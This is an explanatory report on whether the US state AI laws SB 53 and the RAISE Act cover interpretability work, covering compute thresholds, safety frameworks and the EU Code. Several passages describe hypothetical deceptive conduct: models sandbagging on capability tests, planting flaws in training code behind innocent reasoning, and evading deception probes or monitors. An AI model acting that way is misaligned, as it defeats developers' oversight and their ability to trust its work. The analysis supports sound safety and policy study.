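# Whether US frontier AI transparency laws cover interpretability work

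## What the two state laws require and what interpretability is

California and New York each have a law that requires the companies behind the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. California's is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Neither law mentions or requires interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, but several of the duties can still cover it indirectly. A company that promises interpretability work in its safety document has to keep the promise, and a company that relies on it to judge a catastrophic risk may have to summarise what it found. The laws apply only to models above a certain size, and it emerged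 in December 2026 that many leading models may not be large enough.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed a different bill in 2025. A chapter amendment (a follow-up bill that revises a newly passed law) then repealed that text and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

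### The duties

Some duties fall on every developer of a frontier model, which is roughly a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Others fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The main duties are the same in both states:

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the laws call a "frontier AI framework". It describes how the company assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risk, under ten listed topics. The company must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
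- Any frontier developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, must publish a transparency report. For smaller companies some basic facts are enough, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. All of this can go into a system card, the long report on abilities, tests and safeguards that developers often publish with a new model.
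- A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its frontier models. The default is every three months. In California the company can specify another reasonable schedule; in New York the state has to agree to it.
- A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, a category of four kinds of event that includes certain deception of the developer by a model. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. Both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.
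- Both laws forbid a frontier developer to say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose, or about how it manages them. For large frontier developers the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

Developers send the incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in California, and in New York to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The New York office also collects a disclosure statement from each large frontier developer listing its owners and contact points, which California does not require. In both states the attorney general enforces the five duties by suing for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to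 $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under them.

### Catastrophic risk

Nearly all of these duties depend on one definition, which is the same in both laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

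- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The excluded risks include those from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model of this kind, and those from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm from a model combined with other software is also excluded if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

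This leaves a lot of interpretability research outside the laws. Tracing why a model flatters its users or makes up citations is interpretability work, but the finding has no obvious connection to 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Of the three listed scenarios, the weapons one is probably the easiest to study from the outside, since an evaluator can ask the model for help and grade the answers. Evading control is harder to study that way because a model that was going to escape its developer's oversight might give no sign of it in testing. Evidence from inside the model could provide information that its answers don't.

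### Looking inside a model

A language model is a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how each input becomes an output. When someone types a question, the model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and passes those lists through many layers. The intermediate results are called activations, and the weights and activations together are the model's internals. Anyone with the right access can record all of these numbers, but people can't understand them just by reading them. Interpretability is the attempt to make sense of them, and three methods cover much of what developers do in practice.

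The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations. Suppose a developer wants to know when a conversation is about making a nerve agent. Researchers run a few thousand passages through the model, half of them on that subject and half on other things, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups, in its basic form w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are numbers learned from the examples. A score above zero means the concept is probably present. The probe takes very little computation, so the developer can run it while the model serves customers to flag suspicious conversations, including obliquely worded ones. Good accuracy shows only that the information is present at that layer, though. The model may not use it, and the probe may have learned a neighbouring concept, such as chemistry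 in general.

Steering alters the activations to see what changes. Researchers find a direction v that corresponds to a concept, for instance by subtracting the average activations on ordinary text from the average on text about the concept. They then replace h with h + αv as the model runs, where α sets the strength. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did something similar with a pattern in one Claude model that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Because steering is an intervention, it gives evidence about cause that a probe cannot. A safety team could use it to suppress whatever pattern marks an input as a likely test, then check whether the model behaves worse.

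The bridge pattern is an example of a feature, a pattern of activation that corresponds to something a person can name. Feature analysis breaks a model's activations down into a large dictionary of these patterns, only a few of which are active at any moment. Circuit analysis then traces how they affect one another between question and answer. In 2025 another Anthropic team asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between the features for Dallas and the answer, Austin, they found features for Texas, and when they swapped in the features for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model was at least partly working out the state as an intermediate step, rather than just recalling a memorised pairing. This is the most informative of the three methods and also the most laborious. A circuit usually explains only part of the computation behind one answer, which is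 far too little to judge whether a model is safe.

Behavioural testing, by contrast, judges a model by its outputs alone. Evaluators ask it questions, try to trick it into misbehaving (red-teaming), or give it a long task and watch what it does. To check for the nerve-agent problem, they might ask for help in a thousand different ways and count the useful replies. This needs no access to the weights, anyone can repeat it, and it measures the behaviour that eventually does the harm. But it covers only the situations somebody thought to test, and a model may act differently when the input looks like a test. Interpretability might catch some of what behavioural testing misses, but its results have to be interpreted, and a wrong interpretation can be hard to spot. Developers who use both mostly treat them as complements.

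Current models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn why a model did what it did. This reasoning is text that the model produces, although companies often hide it from users, which can make reading it seem like looking inside the model. The text can leave out or misstate what drove the answer. If "internals" means weights and activations, then reading the reasoning is a form of behavioural testing. It becomes interpretability when someone checks the reasoning against the activations, for example by using a probe to look for a consideration missing from the written reasoning. The distinction matters for the state laws because a company can say that it monitors its model's "thinking" and mean only that it reads this text.

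### Four ways a law can reach a practice

A law can affect interpretability work without naming it. If a company has built the nerve-agent probe, a statute might affect that work in four ways, which differ a lot in strength.

1. The law requires the practice. A clause would say that every large developer must examine a model's activations before release. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has such a clause.
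2. The law makes a promise of the practice binding. The company writes in its safety framework that it will run the probe on every new frontier model. Both laws penalise a large frontier developer for failing to follow its own framework, so skipping the probe can become a violation.
3. The law makes the results reportable. The company runs the probe as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. It was free not to, but once it has done so, a summary of the assessment and its results belongs in the transparency report.
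4. The law leaves room for the practice. The text speaks of assessing risks and applying mitigations, and a probe is a perfectly good way to do either. A company that never looks inside its models has also broken no rule.

Only the requirement is unavoidable. The binding promise depends on wording that the company drafts, and the reporting duty depends on what the company chose to run. A cautious legal department could therefore promise less or keep interpretability out of the formal risk assessment. The statutes permit both, so finding out whether companies have done so means checking their documents.

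### Which models and companies the laws cover

Both states define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 25,000 of them would take about four months to reach the threshold.

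The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. For example, a hypothetical company that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations on the original run and 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does so alone. That total also counts toward any later version built on the model. Neither text mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a bigger one. On a literal reading, the bigger model's compute probably doesn't count toward the smaller model's total, which would put some very capable models below the threshold.

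A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train such a model, and it counts as a large one if it also meets the $500 million revenue test. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a small lab with a high-revenue parent company counts as large. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

New York also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. SB 53 has no matching exemption. The difference is probably small for people who study model internals. Much academic interpretability work uses models that someone else trained and released, and both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power. A university group that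 steers or lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model uses far less. The same is true of an interpretability start-up or non-profit, which the exemption does not cover.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Until then, outsiders could reasonably assume that every new model from a leading company was above the threshold.

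If that figure covered only the original training run, reinforcement learning could push some of these models over the threshold. A post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified on social media that the figure does include reinforcement learning and other later training. If this second-hand report is right, Kaplan's number is close to what the statutes measure. Kaplan did not say which models are above the threshold and which are below it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0 are below it, and that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above it.

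Anthropic itself almost certainly remains a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and one model over the threshold is enough, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. But most of the duties attach to the model as well as to the company. For a Claude model under 10^26 operations they work out as follows:

| Duty | What triggers it | A model under the threshold |
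|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's frontier models | The company needs a framework but need not extend it to this model |
| Transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | No report due |
| Internal-use summaries | Internal use of frontier models | No summary due |
| Incident reports | Incidents involving frontier models | No report due, though California encourages one |
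| Ban on false statements | Catastrophic risk from frontier models, or compliance with the framework | Probably covers only claims about how the company follows its framework |
| Whistleblower protection (California only) | Catastrophic risk from any of the company's foundation models | Applies |

The last row comes from a separate part of SB 53, which protects employees responsible for safety risks when they report a danger. That part defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no compute threshold. An Anthropic safety researcher who found something alarming in the activations of a smaller Claude model could therefore be legally protected for reporting it to the attorney general, even though the company had no duty to report it. The researcher would still need reasonable cause to believe that the finding revealed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk,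 or a violation of the act.

Much of what Anthropic publishes about the insides of its models may therefore be voluntary. If a system card for a model under the threshold describes probes and steering experiments, the company could drop that chapter from the next one without breaching the transparency-report duty in either state. Outsiders would not know whether the duty had applied, because neither law requires a developer to disclose how much compute it used. If Nesov's guesses are right, the laws would still cover the strongest models, for which evidence from the inside matters most, but that may change. Nesov also guesses that the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer training methods get about three times as much out of each operation. If so, a model of the same ability would now need about 1 × 10^26, and a model at exactly that figure would not be a frontier model,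 since the laws cover only models that used more.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review three of the law's definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend changes so that they keep applying to the actual frontier. The department can only recommend, so changing a definition would take a new act. No draft of the first review appears to be public as of early December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

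The department has to weigh several criteria that conflict. A good definition should let a company work out before training whether the law will apply, be simple, and be verifiable by people outside the company. Training compute does well on the first two, because a developer plans its compute in advance and can add it up. It does badly on outside verification, if Kaplan is right about the public estimates. Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it as a basis for voluntary limits that a company would not cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A developer can forecast the loss but knows it for certain only after the run, and outsiders again depend on the company to publish it. Kaplan also points out that the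 loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning.

A second California process has moved faster but had a different brief. In September 2026 Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws. The order lists four topics that the agency must at least address, including independent audits and the definition of a critical safety incident, but not the definition of a frontier model. The agency's recommendations, which *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced on 18 November, address coverage in one respect, by proposing state-set baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. New York has no dedicated review of its definitions, but from 1 January 2028 its new office must publish an annual report that includes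 any updates it recommends to the RAISE Act, and these could include changes to the compute threshold.

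## The safety framework duty and model internals

A company with a model above the threshold must publish a safety framework, which is the most natural place for it to commit to interpretability work. The framework must cover ten topics, but none refers to a method of looking inside a model. The closest topic is models that get around their developer's oversight, a risk that is hard to assess from outputs alone. New York also requires more detail than California, which could matter to a company that already relies on evidence from model internals.

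### The ten topics

The California list is in section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, which appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Section 1421(1) of the RAISE Act has the same topics in the same order. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds the developer uses to tell whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
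3. applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer;
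8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance that ensures the company carries out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use of the models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms.

Weights are the only part of a model's internals that either law names, and neither mentions activations. Both laws define weights much as researchers do, but treat them only as something to secure. Weights appear only in the cybersecurity topic and in the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of or tampering with weights that results in death or injury.

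Security measures such as protecting model weights are normal in frontier AI rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine state, international and industry frameworks as they stood in June 2026, and nearly all of them included such measures.

### Thresholds

A threshold in a safety framework is a level of model ability at which the company has to take further steps, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. A company might set one at the point where a model could help a person with basic chemistry training make a nerve agent. The obvious way to find out whether a model has reached that threshold is to have it attempt the task. A probe could show that the model's activations carry information about nerve agents, but not whether the model can turn that information into a workable plan or talk a novice through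 the step that usually goes wrong.

Interpretability is more useful for studying what a model tends to do, or what it hides, than for measuring what it can do. Two models could be equally able to sabotage a codebase but differ in whether they ever would. Researchers call this ability a capability and the tendency to use it a propensity. The threshold topic covers only capabilities, so a company can address it fully without discussing propensities.

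The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, draws the same distinction explicitly. Its chapter on the most advanced models appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. The Code counts the ability to evade human oversight as a capability. Its examples of propensities include a model's tendency to deceive and resistance to having its goals changed.

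Interpretability can still help check whether a capability test is accurate. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly (sandbagging), and its low score would look the same as a real lack of ability. Researchers could suppress the activation pattern that marks an input as a test, then run the same questions again. If the score jumps, the original result was too low. A company could properly describe this check under the threshold topic, since it is part of how the company assesses the threshold. The company could also bring out hidden ability without interpretability, by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. Neither law sets a standard for how thoroughly a company must rule out sandbagging.

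### Mitigations and the release decision

The mitigation topic covers any method. A probe that flags conversations about nerve agents is a mitigation, and so is an ordinary text classifier. A company could call either one "automated monitoring" in its framework, and readers would not know which it used.

Mitigations aimed at propensities fit this topic a little less well. Both laws tie mitigations to the results of the capability assessments, so steering a model away from deception would come under this topic only if the company had set a threshold for a capability such as evading oversight. Many companies might set one, because evading the developer's control is one of the three scenarios in the definition of catastrophic risk.

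Before releasing a model, the company also has to review whether its mitigations are adequate. Suppose it has trained a model to refuse every request about nerve agents, and the model has refused a thousand test requests in a row. That is good evidence that the model will refuse similar requests, but the knowledge may still be there, and an unusual prompt or a little fine-tuning might recover it. A probe of the model's internals could help determine whether the knowledge remains. Evaluators could also attempt the fine-tuning and see whether the knowledge returns, and this behavioural test would probably be more convincing. Interpretability is useful here, but the laws let the company choose another method.

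### Circumventing oversight

The internal-use topic is the strongest basis in either law for covering interpretability work. It requires a company to describe how it deals with catastrophic risk from using its own models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", and behavioural testing is least reliable for this kind of risk.

A developer might have its newest model write most of the code for training the next one, while a second model reads every transcript and sends anything suspicious to a human reviewer. The newest model would circumvent this oversight if it planted a subtle flaw in the training code and gave an innocent account of the change in its written reasoning. To assess the risk, the developer needs to estimate how likely the model is to attempt this and how likely the monitoring is to catch it.

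Behavioural testing works well for the monitoring, because staff can instruct a model to plant flaws and count how many the monitor finds. It works much less well for finding out whether a model is inclined to plant flaws uninstructed, because a model that would misbehave only when unobserved produces the same outputs as a harmless one while it is being observed. The two models' activations might still differ. A probe trained on known examples of deception could respond when a model plants a flaw, or researchers could suppress the model's recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour changes. Neither result would be conclusive. A probe trained on staged deception may miss real deception, and there are few confirmed real cases to check it against.

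This topic is also worded more broadly than the threshold topic. It covers assessing and managing catastrophic risk without mentioning capabilities, so evidence about propensities fits directly. The word "including" means that a framework must address the circumvention of oversight. A framework that discussed internal use at length but left this out would be incomplete in both states.

Even so, a company can cover the topic without examining the model's activations. It might argue that the model is not yet capable enough to evade the monitoring, or that the monitoring would catch almost any attempt, whatever the model's inclinations. Both arguments rest on behavioural tests, and both may be right for a particular model. They get weaker as models improve, because a test of the monitoring is only informative if the staged attempts are at least as good as those the model could make by itself.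 The laws don't specify when such arguments stop being enough.

The same clause also applies if the company uses interpretability for oversight. A deception probe running on internal agents is an oversight mechanism, so the framework has to address the risk that a model gets around it. A model could do this without planning to. If the developer trained the model to keep the probe's score low, the training would reward both honesty and deception that the probe can't detect, because either would lower the score.

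The explicit reference to circumventing oversight covers only internal use, and only risks on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. When a company offers the same model to customers, the closest equivalent is the risk of the model evading control. The framework has to address that risk through thresholds and mitigations, which again concern the model's capabilities.

### California's wording and New York's

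A California framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, while a New York framework "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them.

Most commentary either focuses on the verbs or doesn't notice a difference. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that the choice between "approaches" and "handles" may not be substantive. If it is, Gluck thinks "handles" modestly signals an expectation of actual implementation rather than a high-level description. The chart's paraphrase of the New York law omits "in detail". *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Cooley, describes the framework requirements as copied from California and doesn't list the extra words among the differences. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier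 AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, also treats the language as the same.

The words are still in the law, and they don't look like a slip in one bill, since the companion Assembly bill on the New York State Senate website has them too. They may be left over from the version the legislature passed in 2025. According to an earlier edition of Gluck's chart, from October 2025, that version required a description "in detail" only of the developer's testing procedure. The final law has no separate topic for testing procedures, but it requires detail on all ten topics.

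A court would probably give the words some effect, because judges generally presume that every word in a statute has one. That presumption is stronger when a legislature has copied nearly all of a passage but changed the words at issue. The company's best reply would be that New York rewrote its law to match California's, so a framework that satisfies one state's law should satisfy the other's. New York's law is not yet in force, so no court has had a reason to decide the question.

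The developer with the deception probe could write in its California framework that it monitors internal use of its models for attempts to circumvent oversight and refers worrying cases to a safety team. That statement describes an approach, but it would be hard to call detailed because it gives very little information about how the company handles the problem. If the probe is a large part of the monitoring, a detailed account would have to include the fact that the company reads activations, roughly what the probe detects, which internal uses it covers and what happens after an alert.

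In New York, the words "in detail" probably oblige a developer to describe any interpretability work it relies on to assess or manage a catastrophic risk. The duty wouldn't cover research the developer doesn't use for that purpose, so a company could publish dozens of papers on how its models do arithmetic or write poetry and properly leave that work out of its framework.

The law doesn't define "in detail", so a company could describe its staffing and escalation procedures at length while being vague about what the monitor reads. Both states also allow redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer would have a reasonable case for redacting details of a probe, since a full description could help people evade it and might end up in the training data of the model it monitors. The company would still have to describe the character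 of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York readers might therefore learn that the company had withheld something about its monitoring without learning what it was.

If a framework was not detailed enough to comply, New York's attorney general could seek a penalty for failure to publish a compliant document. The state's new AI office could also define "in detail" in advance, because the version of the act published by the New York State Senate authorises the office to adopt implementing rules.

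California's act lacks the extra words, but it has a rule of interpretation that New York's doesn't. Section 5(b) of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the act to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". In its findings, which give some idea of those purposes, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and names loss of control as one of the catastrophic risks behind the law. New York's corresponding finding refers to catastrophic risks without naming any.

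If a California framework was too brief to show how the company assessed the risk of a model circumventing oversight, the attorney general could use the law's liberal construction clause to argue that the framework didn't really describe an approach. The practical difference between the states may therefore be smaller than the wording of their laws suggests. However, liberal construction only helps a court choose among meanings the text can bear. It could support a demand that a company describe what it does more fully, but hardly a demand that it take up a new kind of research.

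### Standards and best practices

The topic on standards could make the laws require interpretability without mentioning it. That depends on whether companies must follow recognised standards and whether any of those standards call for examining model internals, such as activations.

Read literally, the duty requires the developer to describe how it approaches, or handles, "incorporating" standards and best practices into its framework. A strict reading assumes that the developer does incorporate them, so a framework that adopted none would not comply. On a looser reading, the developer need only explain its approach, and could say that it considered the available standards and found none suitable.

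A sentence in SB 53 about transparency reports can support either a strict or a loose reading of the framework duty. It says developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practices in what they disclose. A strict reader would point out that California's legislature knew how to make best practices optional and didn't do so for frameworks. A looser reader would reply that it would be strange to make best practices voluntary in the report on each model and compulsory in the framework behind it. New York left that sentence out, as Gluck notes, so neither argument is available there.

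The looser reading seems to fit the list as a whole better. The topic on third parties is worded the same way, requiring a framework to describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess risks. CSIS reads the final California law as leaving outside audits optional and requiring developers only to disclose whether they used them. If that wording doesn't require a company to use third parties, "incorporating" standards probably doesn't require it to adopt any particular one. Neither law lists which standards count or explains what to do when two of them conflict, and one would expect such provisions if adoption were compulsory.

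Once a company writes that its framework follows a given standard, that promise is as binding as any other in the framework.

"Industry-consensus best practices" is vaguer still, since neither law defines it. The findings in both states identify only one industry best practice, which is creating, using and publishing safety frameworks. The EU Code defines best practice as whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks at a given time. It separately defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

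Most interpretability probably belongs in the second category for now. Monitoring with probes is simple and takes little compute, so it could become an accepted practice fairly soon. Circuit analysis is much further away because it takes a great deal of work to explain part of one answer. The word "consensus" also means that slower companies have some influence over what qualifies. If two leading developers examined activations before every release and a third saw no point in it, the practice would be good but not obviously a consensus one.

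Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, is an obvious candidate for a national standard, and papers from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, might be evidence of an industry consensus. The EU Code is harder to classify because it is a regulatory code for one jurisdiction rather than a conventional international standard, but companies that have signed it could reasonably cite it under this topic.

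### What the EU Code contains on internals

The Code is far more detailed than either state law, and it mentions activations. According to the European Commission, the relevant chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold. Many of the Claude models below the state threshold are therefore probably covered in Europe.

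Several passages bear on internals, or appear to:

| Part of the Code | What it contains | How far it reaches inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access for evaluators | Evaluation teams get adequate access, including activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate" | Directly, but it concerns access rather than use |
| Evaluation methods | Examples such as benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations | No interpretability method among the examples |
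| Validity of evaluations | Examples include reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" | Reasoning traces are text |
| Safety mitigations | Examples include monitoring inputs and outputs, and making chain-of-thought reasoning more transparent | No monitoring of activations among the examples |
| Sources of risk | A lack of appropriate explainability or transparency can be a source of systemic risk | Companies must consider it, but no method follows |

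The passage on access matters most because an evaluation team could use activations, logits and gradients to build probes and do much other interpretability work, though the Code doesn't require it to. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word fragment, and gradients measure how a result would change if the numbers inside the model changed slightly. Companies must provide this access "as appropriate", and the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. If a team could not properly assess the risk of losing control of a model without its activations, the company would have to provide them. Companies must also take account of the security risks, since giving more people access to the model's internals creates more ways for the weights to leak.

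The Code's reference to "inner workings" is less relevant to interpretability than it looks, because its example is reasoning traces that evaluators can read, and reading them counts as behavioural testing. The same is true of the emerging mitigations it lists, which include transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning. Overall, the Code deals more with what a model writes about its reasoning than with the computation that produced it.

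The Code could eventually cover interpretability because it requires companies to carry out evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and the methods in the table are only examples. If examining activations became the best available way to find out whether a model was deceiving its developer, the duty could extend to it without an amendment. Under the Code's preamble, a less advanced method is acceptable if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Neither state law has a similar requirement. A company covered by SB 53 can keep the same tests for years if its framework allows it, subject to an annual review that the company conducts itself.

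Under the European Code, a company's framework needs only a "high-level description" of its processes, so New York's "in detail" standard is, at least on paper, more demanding for that document. Companies give the European AI Office the details in a separate report on each model. That report must describe the access that evaluation teams received, so European officials could learn from it whether anyone had worked with the activations. The public might not learn this, because companies publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

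The Code is also optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider can show compliance with the AI Act in other appropriate ways, and the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026.

The Code matters under the American laws mainly if a company adopts it in its own framework. A sentence such as "we take account of the EU Code" would commit the company to very little. A promise to conduct all evaluations in accordance with the Code would arguably allow the attorneys general of California and New York to enforce the Code's provisions on access to activations, even though the Code is voluntary in Europe. The company would still only have to make activations available where the assessment needed them, and would not have to do any particular interpretability work.

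### The case for a score of zero

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, judges SB 53 much less favorably. It rates the law against ten principles on a four-level scale and gives explainability a 0, for "absent". The stated reasons are that the law does not require explainable AI, mechanistic interpretability (research that works out the computations inside a model) or audits of chain-of-thought reasoning. Data stewardship is the only other principle with a 0, and none of the ten gets more than a 2, for "partial".

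The zero accurately describes what SB 53 requires. None of the ten topics makes a developer explain why its model produced a given output, and a company could comply with all of them indefinitely without recording an activation. A broader objection in the analysis is that the law only makes companies disclose their intentions, while good governance needs demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. By that standard, the option to describe interpretability work under the topic on internal use adds little, and a company may have no such work to describe.

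The scoring looks harsher on explainability than on some other principles. Safety gets a 1, for "vague", although the law requires no particular safety methodology, and reliability gets a 1 although the law doesn't specify any testing of guardrails. If general duties to assess and mitigate risk are enough for a 1 there, the clause on circumventing oversight might justify a 1 for explainability too. But that clause concerns a danger, and explaining the model is only one way to investigate it. The choice between a 0 and a 1 depends on whether the scale measures what a law requires or which topics it addresses.

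The exact numbers probably don't deserve much weight. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) applied the same principles to the bill before it became law and, according to a note at the top, is the unedited output of Claude Opus 4.1. However, the statute supports the stated reasons for the zero.

A tougher law would not necessarily have done better on explainability. The gap analysis finds that SB 1047, the more demanding California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have scored higher on several principles. The analysis names safety, accountability and governance, but not explainability.

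## Why the laws name no testing method

California's drafters required companies to disclose how they test their models but let them choose the tests, so the law doesn't name interpretability or any other method. The main documents behind the two laws give no sign that legislators considered naming interpretability and decided against it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in April 2025 that transparency rules should cover how companies use interpretability, but Anthropic did not repeat this in its public statements on the California bill.

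### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went well beyond disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing on the later bill, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance. The bill left the developer to decide how to make the assessment and didn't mention interpretability. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use, and that it lacked a basis in evidence about where the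 technology was heading.

Newsom then commissioned a working group. Its June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended more transparency about safety practices and testing before release, among other things. The body of the report never uses the word "interpretability", but one passage comes close to the subject. It notes that models can often recognise a test, so the results could understate the harm, and says that "better understanding the technology" will be critical, citing Amodei's essay as an example. The report makes no recommendation based on this passage. Elsewhere it observes that open model weights allow "deeper inspection", which some safety research needs.

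The group had a good reason not to recommend particular tests, since it considered current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc". It did not object in principle to prescriptive rules, and it praised building codes that fix the height of a stair. It also pointed out that the federal government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt.

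New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in the same month. That version required a detailed description of the testing procedure and records good enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It mentioned neither interpretability nor explainability. The rule on records suits behavioural tests better, because repeating an experiment on activations requires access to the weights.

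The July 2025 version of SB 53 was closer to that New York bill than the final law is. It would have required companies to describe "in specific detail" their testing procedures for catastrophic risk, separately addressing those for internal use and for models that circumvent oversight. Companies would also have had to say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. Amendments that the bill's author accepted would have required companies to explain in every transparency report why the evidence led to the stated results, and to disclose any limitations in the assessments behind the decision to release.

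Even that version named no method. According to the committee's July analysis, the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks but prescribes no standards. The sponsors presented this as a strength and argued that companies need only be open about the approaches they already use.

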